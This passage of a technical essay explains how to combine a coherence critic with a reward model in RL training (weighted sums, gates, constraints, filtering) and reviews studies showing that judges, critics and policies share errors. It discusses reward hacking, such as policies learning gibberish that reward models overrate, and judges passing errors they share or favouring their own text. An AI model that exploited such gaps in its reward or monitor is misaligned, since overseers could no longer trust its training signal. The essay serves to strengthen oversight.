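| D, gibberish that the critic accepts | 5 | 0.8 | +0.73 |

Without the critic, the update makes both pieces of gibberish more likely and both sensible answers less likely. The critic correctly gives C a low score but wrongly passes D.

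### Adding the two scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, r + λc, where λ is the number of reward points that a perfect critic score is worth. With λ = 3, the totals are 4.7, 3.7, 6.3 and 7.4. C still ranks above A, and its advantage is still positive, at +0.54. A overtakes C only when

2 + 0.9λ > 6 + 0.1λ

which requires a λ greater than 5.

No fixed λ is safe if the reward model's scores have no upper limit. The two sets of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored 16 and 26 points above GPT-5's answers. If a critic gave the gibberish 0.1 and GPT-5's answers 0.9, λ would have to exceed about 20 for the first set and about 33 for the second to rank GPT-5's answers higher. But at λ = 33, an error of just 0.1 in the critic's score would shift the reward by 3.3 points, enough to override large differences in helpfulness between sensible answers.

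The nominal λ is also not the weight that the critic ends up with. GRPO divides the totals by their standard deviation, and Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out what this does to the weights. The critic's effective weight is

λ × (standard deviation of c) / (standard deviation of the total)

In the example, the standard deviations are 0.33 for c, 2.06 for r and 1.43 for the total. With λ = 3, the critic's effective weight is therefore 0.70 and the reward's is 1.45. The critic has about half as much weight as the reward in the update, even though its nominal weight is three times as large. Changing λ also changes the reward's effective weight, because it changes the standard deviation of the total.

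Girgis and colleagues instead standardize each score within the group and add the results. With equal weights, the four advantages become −0.05, −0.54, −0.51 and +1.10, so the update now makes C somewhat less likely. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose the same method for another reason. If a group has two answers and one fails both of two pass/fail checks, GRPO gives the other an advantage of +1 whether it passes one check or both, because standardizing the total erases the difference. Standardizing each check separately gives an answer that passes both an advantage of +2.

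Standardizing the two scores separately does not guarantee that gibberish will score below coherent answers. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises this objection for agents that act as caregivers, where an interaction that breaks a safety rule and scores 8 for reaching its goal could still come out ahead of a safe one that scores 5. The two scores can also cancel. If fifteen ordinary answers get identical scores and the sixteenth is gibberish with a higher r and a lower c, its standardized scores are +3.87 and −3.87. With equal weights these sum to zero, so the critic's weight has to be larger than the reward's for the update to discourage the gibberish.

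### When the critic scores every answer alike

A critic that gives all answers to a prompt the same score has no effect on a weighted sum under GRPO. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, state the reason as a lemma. If a constant k goes on top of every score in the group, the mean also rises by k and the standard deviation stays the same:

[(r + k) − (mean + k)] / standard deviation = (r − mean) / standard deviation

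If the critic gave all four answers 0.9, λ = 3 would add 2.7 to each total, and C would keep its advantage of +1.21. This cancellation can also be useful when a critic is harsher on poems than on business letters, because the difference doesn't affect the advantages as long as it is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Han and colleagues tested an LLM judge that gave nearly every sample the same score. In their system, TraceLift, a policy writes out its reasoning, and a second, frozen model uses that reasoning to write a program. Half of the reward depends on whether the program works. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by how much more often the frozen model succeeds with the reasoning than without it. When a prompted LLM judge supplied the quality score, 573 of 600 logged samples received full marks. The system trained with this judge solved 51.5 percent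 of the coding problems, compared with 54.9 percent when the quality score came from a reward model trained to tell sound reasoning from subtly altered versions of it. With no quality score, the system solved 52.3 percent.

A coherence critic normally gives the answers in a group near-identical scores, because in most groups every answer makes sense. This is a problem only when a group contains a nonsensical answer and the critic scores it like the rest.

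### Gating the reward

A gate keeps r if c reaches a threshold and otherwise replaces it with a fixed failing score. With a threshold of 0.5 and a failing score of 0, the four answers score 2, 1, 0 and 5, and their advantages are about 0, −0.53, −1.07 and +1.60. The update makes C less likely, however high the reward model had scored it. But D's advantage has more than doubled, because C's high score no longer raises the group's mean. The good answer's score equals the mean, so the update doesn't reinforce it.

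The failing score must lie below every passing score. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a failing score of 0 may not be low enough. If every r in the example were 4 points lower, the gated scores would be −2, −3, 0 and 1. C would score higher than both sensible answers despite failing, and its advantage would be +0.63.

How far below matters as well:

| Failing score | A | B | C | D |
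|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.53 | −1.07 | +1.60 |
| −10 | +0.44 | +0.26 | −1.67 | +0.97 |
| −100 | +0.56 | +0.54 | −1.73 | +0.63 |

A very low failing score lowers the mean, so every passing answer gets a positive advantage. It also raises the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the passing answers' advantages. With a failing score of −100, the policy learns to avoid C but learns almost nothing about the difference between a good answer and a fair one.

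*CARE* (2026) describes a training method that multiplies the reward by 1 or 0 for each check against a known exploit, so a single failure reduces the whole reward to zero. This works as a penalty only if rewards cannot be negative, since multiplying a reward of −2 by zero raises it to zero. The method uses these checks only for specific exploits, and an LLM judge grades logical coherence as one of the ordinary qualities.

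A one-sided veto avoids the problem with negative scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this kind of veto for image generators. A failed check cancels a positive preference reward but leaves a zero or negative one unchanged. Passing earns no bonus, so the checks don't add another score for the policy to maximize. With a weighted sum and λ = 3, by contrast, the policy can earn another 0.6 points by raising c from 0.8 to 1 on an answer that already makes sense.

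The effect of the one-sided veto still depends on where zero lies. It gives the same result as the gate when applied to the four raw scores. When it is applied to the standardized scores instead, it lowers C from +1.21 to 0 but leaves A at −0.73 and B at −1.21, because C's high score has already raised the mean. The policy then stops learning to write C but still learns to avoid the good answer.

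Liu and colleagues compared weighting a reward with gating it in an experiment on mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model maximized it first, at the expense of correctness. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly helped. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

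They then gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. With separately standardized rewards, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the model's 55.4 percent before training, and raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The gate enforced the intended priority better than moderate changes to the reward weights did. However, it relied on known solutions to check the answers, which a critic does not have.

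### Taking the lower of the two scores

Another rule puts r and c on a common scale and uses the smaller of the two, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies a related idea to grading checklists. When each item earns its own points, a policy can collect points for the easy items and neglect the one that matters. The paper proposes grouping the items and awarding points for a group only if the answer satisfies every item in it.

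Taking the minimum requires putting r and the critic's score on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the ranking. If the developer divides r by 5 and caps it at 1, the four minimums are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and C comes last. Dividing by 10 gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and C ties with B. Dividing by 30 gives about 0.07, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.17, and C scores higher than the good answer. If the scale makes r too small, the reward is nearly always the lower score, so the critic has little effect.

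The opposite error makes c the lower score for most answers, so the policy trains directly on the critic's score. A gate puts less pressure on the policy to raise that score, because once an answer clears the threshold, a higher critic score doesn't increase its reward.

### A constraint with an adjustable weight

Instead of fixing λ in advance, a developer can state the result that the critic's scores should reach and let training find the weight. The aim becomes to maximize the average reward while keeping the average critic score at or above a target θ. The standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns this into a single expression:

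average r + μ × (average c − θ)

Training updates the policy to increase this expression and the multiplier μ to decrease it. So μ grows while the average critic score is below the target and shrinks, though never below zero, while the score is above it.

In the four-answer example, the average critic score is 0.675. Suppose the target is 0.85, and μ starts at 3 and grows by the full shortfall of 0.175 after each update. If the policy kept writing the same four answers, C would have a positive advantage for the first eight updates, and μ would need twelve increases to pass 5, the point at which A overtakes C. Training can therefore reinforce nonsense before μ is large enough to discourage it.

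It also limits only the average score. If sensible answers score 0.9 and gibberish scores 0.1, a policy can write gibberish one time in sixteen and still average 0.85. Girgis and colleagues use pass/fail checks, so their target is a permitted failure rate, which they set at 1 percent in their driving experiment.

That experiment tests a constraint against a gate and a weighted sum. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to steer a car through simulated scenes. The benchmark's score multiplies pass/fail safety checks, such as causing no collisions, by an average of measures such as progress and comfort. The model scored 0.651 before reinforcement learning. The results on ordinary driving scenes were:

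- 0.445 with a sum of raw scores at equal weights
- 0.612 with the benchmark's own product as the reward, which works as a hard gate
- 0.774 with constraints and separately standardized scores

The gate thus left the model worse than before. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost information, since one violation reduces the reward to zero however well the car drove otherwise. If every answer in a group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The starting model left the drivable area in about a fifth of the scenes, so many attempts scored zero. A language model that seldom writes nonsense would lose less information to a gate, so the driving result should not count heavily against using one for coherence.

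Girgis and colleagues also tested their method on school mathematics problems, with brevity as the main reward and correctness as one of the constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 76.8 percent under Liu and colleagues' method, which had made answers much shorter but less accurate.

Researchers had earlier added constraints to RLHF to counter overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards, one for overlap in wording with a reference reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other automatic text measures as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward score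 at which quality peaks the "proxy point".

Each reward has its own proxy point, the score beyond which raising it further lowers quality, so training with two rewards has no single good stopping point. The proxy points also shift when both rewards are used. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, and its peak was not where the two separate proxy points suggested. They attribute the shift to correlation, since training that raises one score also moves the other. Targets taken from the joint peak gave better results than targets found one reward at a time. The study covers only one pair of rewards, so it does not establish how the shift depends on the strength of the correlation. A reward model and a critic are likely to correlate too, because graders usually prefer answers that make sense, so a critic target tuned alone may be wrong when the reward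 model is also used.

Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting model while holding each reward at its proxy point. The multipliers can become negative, so that training lowers a score that is too high. Unlike a minimum critic score, this method also treats a very high reward as a warning sign. In the four-answer example, it would penalize C for its score of 6 if the target were 2. The method performed better than fixed weights when training ran three times as long.

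The method is sensitive to the targets, however, and setting them 10 percent too low or too high reduced quality. Finding the right targets requires some access to the true measure, which for real text means human graders or a judge the developer already trusts. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to find them, and also tried a search that adjusts the targets within a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used a version of the method, adapted to a single learned reward model, as a baseline.

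### Leaving the answer out of the update

A developer can also discard the answers that the critic rejects, and it is better to do so before GRPO computes the advantages. Dropping C first gives A, B and D advantages of −0.39, −0.98 and +1.37. If the developer drops C afterwards, the other three keep the advantages they had without the critic, and C's high score still lowers the good answer's advantage.

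Either way, C gets no negative advantage, so the update doesn't directly discourage the policy from writing it again. But dropping does less harm than a gate when the critic wrongly rejects a good answer. A gate gives that answer the same score as gibberish, while dropping only wastes it.

Large training runs already discard answers for other reasons, and a critic's verdict could be used in the same way. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model trained with 4,096 answers per batch, describes a mask that removes an entire answer if any token in it is less than a hundred-thousandth as likely under the model being trained as under the copy that generated the answer. *EFRame* (2025) describes a method that removes below-average answers to hard prompts to keep the many poor answers from outweighing the few good ones. It discards more than 95 percent of the samples in that phase.

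### False alarms and the price of a verdict

Most policies write little nonsense at first, so even an accurate critic's flags are mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are nonsensical, and the critic catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the good answers. It flags 9 bad answers and about 50 good ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags are right. If 300 answers were nonsensical, it would flag 270 bad answers and about 35 good ones, and 89 percent of its flags would be right. The critic is therefore much more useful when a run is going wrong than early in a healthy run.

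With 9 real catches and about 50 early false alarms, rejecting every answer the critic flags helps overall only if accepting a nonsensical answer does more than 5.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is plausible when the reward model scores the nonsense highly, because GRPO would then strongly reinforce it.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 in the four-answer example rejects D as well as C, and the good answer now gets the highest advantage, +1.51. But D's critic score is only 0.1 below A's, so in a real run a threshold that high would also reject good answers that the critic happens to score at 0.8. A fixed threshold is also sensitive to harshness that affects every answer to a prompt, which cancels out in a weighted sum. If the critic scores all poems low, every answer to a request for a poem may fail, and the policy then learns nothing from that prompt.

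GRPO needs a verdict on every sampled answer, so a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would require about 5.3 million critic calls. A critic that returns a single word uses fairly little compute, because it can process all of an answer's tokens in parallel, while the policy has to generate them one at a time. Written critiques take much more compute. With 28 candidate critiques per answer, as in CriticGPT, the same run would need almost 150 million critiques.

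More computation per verdict does not always produce a better verdict. Han and colleagues measured how useful a piece of reasoning was by running their frozen model with and without it. The final system solved 53.8 percent of the coding problems when the measurement used one run of each kind, 54.9 percent with three and 53.2 percent with five.

A developer can make fewer calls to the critic by checking only the answers that the reward model scores well, since the training update already makes the others less likely. This also raises the share of the critic's flags that are correct. For example, checking only the 250 highest-scoring answers out of 1,000 takes a quarter of the calls. If those 250 include all 10 nonsensical answers, the critic flags 9 of them and 12 of the 240 good ones, so about 43 percent of its flags are correct.

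### Using the critic outside training

The critic can filter answers without its scores reaching the optimizer. In best-of-n sampling, a system can discard the answers the critic rejects and return the highest-reward answer that remains. Of the four example answers, this returns D instead of C, which is no better for the reader, but a threshold of 0.85 would return A.

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the critic will pass at least one nonsensical answer. If 1 percent of answers are nonsensical and the critic misses a tenth of those, one answer in a thousand is nonsense that the critic passes. Among 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63 percent, and the reward model may well rank it first.

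A critic can also judge a whole model. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes an automated search that produces many candidate models, some of which no longer write sensible text. An LLM judge classifies a candidate's responses to several tasks as gibberish or not, and the search rejects candidates judged to produce gibberish.

A developer can also use this kind of check to decide when to stop a training run. False alarms matter much less here, because the developer watches the overall rate of flags and does not act on any single one. A critic that catches 90 percent of nonsensical answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 5.9 percent of all answers when 1 percent are nonsensical, and 9.3 percent when 5 percent are. In a sample of 1,000 answers, chance moves the rate by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the rise would be easy to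 see, provided that the critic's error rates stay the same as the policy's writing changes.

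## When the critic misses the same errors as the models it checks

In the four-answer example, the critic rejected one piece of gibberish but accepted another that the reward model had also scored highly. A critic's overall error rate doesn't show how often it will err on the same answers as the reward model.

A critic can share errors with the reward model or with the policy. If it shares the reward model's errors, it accepts bad answers that the reward model scores highly, and training reinforces them. If it shares the policy's errors, it accepts mistakes that it would have made itself. For example, if an outdated web page taught the policy that the library opens at nine, a critic trained on the same page will probably accept that answer. Overlap with the policy matters from the first batch, because the policy makes its usual mistakes from the start. Overlap with the reward model matters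 more as training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose the reward model and the critic each miss 10 percent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If not, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the two models miss exactly the same answers. With p for the miss rate,

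P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both models miss if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance of their errors, with a miss counted as 1 and anything else as 0. At ρ = 0.6, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent.

During training, the policy moves towards bad answers that the reward model accepts, so the critic's miss rate on those answers matters more than its miss rate on all bad answers. Dividing the formula by p gives the miss rate on the accepted bad answers, p + ρ(1 − p).

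| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the reward model's misses that the critic also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |

A test on a random sample of bad answers would show a 10 percent miss rate for the critic in all four rows.

If the two models have different miss rates, p and q, the share of bad answers that both miss is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This correlation can be low even when one model misses every answer that the other misses. Suppose the reward model misses 10 percent of bad answers, the critic misses 1 percent, and the reward model misses every answer that the critic misses. The correlation is then about 0.30, the highest value these two rates allow. Yet the critic misses 10 percent of the bad answers that the reward model accepts, ten times its overall rate.

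### An old experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers relied on independent errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

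Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

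Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs. These shared faults occurred at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

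Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second explanation would apply to a developer who uses other models to test a critic, because the tests would reveal the errors that only the critic makes but not those that all the models share.

The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result holds for others or conclude that redundancy is useless. Joint failures were rare, at about 0.13 percent of cases, but ten times as common as they would be if failures were independent.

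### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Two accurate language models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If each is independently right 90 percent of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. A measure of shared mistakes has to subtract this chance agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed such a measure for multiple-choice questions, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

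The first step is to compute the observed agreement, which is the average chance, over all questions, that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives this chance for one question. If one model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49.

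The second step is to compute the agreement expected from independent models. Let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Independent models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

The last step is to express the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

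CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on ten-option questions, their expected agreement is about 0.644. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.30. A value of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often. Unlike error consistency, an older measure, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models score high only if they tend to give the same wrong answers.

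Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether LLM judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 subjects, and had 39 models answer each question once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

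Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 41 percent of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent.

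Part of that correlation is legitimate, because a good model resembles a good judge and also deserves a high score. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models under evaluation, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed statistically significant for every judge. The correlation was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the largest judges, so a better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

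Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to the models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the rise in similarity, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These findings are correlations, so showing that similarity causes lenient judging would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which they call an open problem.

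### Different makers, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate averaged 60 percent for 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33 percent if models chose among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it averaged 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but a critic that makes the same error as the policy still won't catch it.

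Choosing a critic from another company removes only part of the overlap in errors. On Helm, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points. Agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues also found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related.

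They then used some models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted any wrong answer that matched their own. They also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had gotten wrong themselves. A critic can therefore pass errors that it shares with the policy, and it can also raise false alarms that penalize the policy for learning to answer questions the critic gets wrong.

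The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but newer ones show similar overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The judges were right about 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With these figures, the formula above implies that one judge is wrong on about 60 percent of the pairs that another gets wrong. Among six frontier judges, errors correlated at 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models, so using a judge from a different company gave almost no protection. Adjusting for the difficulty of the pairs hardly changed the result.

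The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were right on only 66 percent of the pairs. The formula for unequal miss rates implies that a typical small judge is still wrong on about 43 percent of the pairs that a frontier judge gets wrong, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. A low correlation can therefore come from random errors that reveal little about the stronger model's mistakes.

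*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task closer to a coherence check. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

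About half of these shared errors were contradictions that the judges reported and most annotators did not see. A coherence critic with this bias would reject sensible answers, and a second model would often reject them too. The size of the bias is less certain, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed, and some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained at most 13.5 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved on this dataset.

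*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports an exception to the trend of better models sharing more errors. It compares the failures of 12 models on commonsense questions in which a conspicuous detail leads to the wrong answer. Failures overlapped most among the weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. This may be partly because models that fail often also fail together more often by chance. But the result is a good reason to measure the overlap for a particular pair of models and task instead of inferring it from how capable the models are.

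### The same model in two roles

Using one model as both policy and critic saves resources, but it gives their errors the most opportunity to overlap. A model's mistakes are largely repeatable. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI systems that process mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. Depending on the model, a wrong answer on the second set was 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely when the first answer was wrong as when it was correct. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made 2,014 errors on questions that included some from financial analysts' exams, and 1,213 of those errors were on questions that the model answered consistently. Running the same critic several times would not expose such consistent errors.

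Errors by different models are usually less alike than errors by the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures this for rough numerical estimates. Across four sets of results, the errors in two answers from the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for different models. Errors by models from the same family were not measurably more alike than errors by models from different families.

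Changing a critic's prompt can reduce shared errors as much as changing the model. Hossain and colleagues gave each of five open-weight models two prompts, one asking for the better answer and one asking for grades first. On RewardBench, the same model under the two prompts shared slightly fewer errors than different models did, but on another dataset, UltraFeedback, it shared more.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the author and the judge also share a history. One copy of a model, the author, edited college application essays, and another copy, the judge, graded them from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. Each of 23 essays went through five rounds of editing. The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. Three human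 raters graded every version with the same rubric, without seeing the history.

When copies of GPT-3.5 served as author and judge, the judge scored the edited essays much higher than human raters did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's did not. This happened when both copies were given the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one copy was given three rounds and the other was given one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The GPT-4 judge also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for GPT-4's essays rose in the later rounds.

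The author model in this experiment followed written feedback and its weights did not change, so it was under much weaker pressure than thousands of training updates would apply. For GPT-3.5, human raters and the judge agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising or fell. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they were the same model, and that their shared history made this worse. If so, a critic should not see the policy's earlier drafts or reasoning unless the check requires them.

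### A preference for familiar text

A critic may also accept a bad answer because it resembles the critic's own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by other models and people. This preference counts as a bias if human readers consider the texts equally good. The paper also tests self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from others'. GPT-4 did this on news summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy.

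Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90 percent, and self-preference rose roughly in proportion. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. The researchers take this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, though they say that correlation alone doesn't prove it.

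In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation for much of judges' apparent preference for their own answers. A judge produces an inferior answer mostly on questions it finds difficult, and it is also bad at comparing answers to those questions. To separate self-preference from difficulty, the researchers replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6 percent, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to four earlier studies, only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

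If the critic passes a bad answer because it favours its own style, another model of equal ability can replace it. If it passes the answer because the question is too hard for it to judge reliably, the replacement has to be better at that kind of question.

Authorship labels can also bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not affect the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made a selection. But they raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. A developer can avoid this effect by not telling the critic which model wrote an answer.

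Hiding the author doesn't remove a preference for familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older open-weight families. No judge graded its own text. On average, a judge gave answers from its own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Text from its own family was also more predictable to the judge, with a typical probability per token of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 percent. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also identifies the style of the text and the judge's later training data as influences on self-preference.

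The KL penalty could strengthen this bias in training. It keeps the policy's answers probable under the starting model, so a critic built from that model will keep scoring text that it can easily predict, including fluent errors and repetition.

### Common data and distillation

Different models may share errors because their developers train them on much the same web text, but companies seldom publish their training data, so nobody can test this directly for the leading models. The effect of preference training is easier to test. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small open-weight models with GRPO, the average correlation between the models' errors as judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this kind of training doesn't by itself explain the high correlations among frontier judges. However, they trained only small add-on layers, and companies train their models far more heavily.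 Judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Training a reward model and a critic on the same comparisons is riskier than training them on separate ones. If the graders behind the shared comparisons tended to prefer confident nonsense to a good but hesitant answer, both models would learn that preference. In Bai and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic, the second reward model could reveal drift in the first partly because each was trained on a separate half of the data.

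A different type of critic may still miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, another kind of automated judge, on grading tasks. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include shared assumptions from training, overly literal reading, and a reluctance to award top grades. Some cases may not be model errors, because the human graders followed unstated conventions or disagreed among themselves. The data cannot separate these causes.

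Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs or verdicts, passes errors on more directly. DeepSeek's reward model for general tasks, for example, learned from comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 also served as the critic, it would be checking a reward model that had learned to reproduce its own judgements, including the mistakes. Li and colleagues, cited by Awuni and colleagues, call the general problem preference leakage, which arises when the judge and the source of the training data overlap. There is less evidence about the size of this effect than about the size of self-preference. When Goel and colleagues measured the trend in shared mistakes, they compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from inflating the trend.

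### A judge that answers first

A judge can form its own answer before it sees the policy's, then accept the policy's answer only if the two match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites an earlier test by Zhou in which a judge using this method accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when it reasoned step by step with the policy's answer in view.

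Gozel tested the method on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate programs per run in 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs in each round served as examples for the next. Half of the score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. A separate set of hidden tests, not used for selection, showed which programs were correct. The table gives the number of programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

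| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the judge's program was correct, and the method worked perfectly. On the second, the judge's program wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so the search favoured programs with the same fault. In one of the two runs, the final programs scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's program, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

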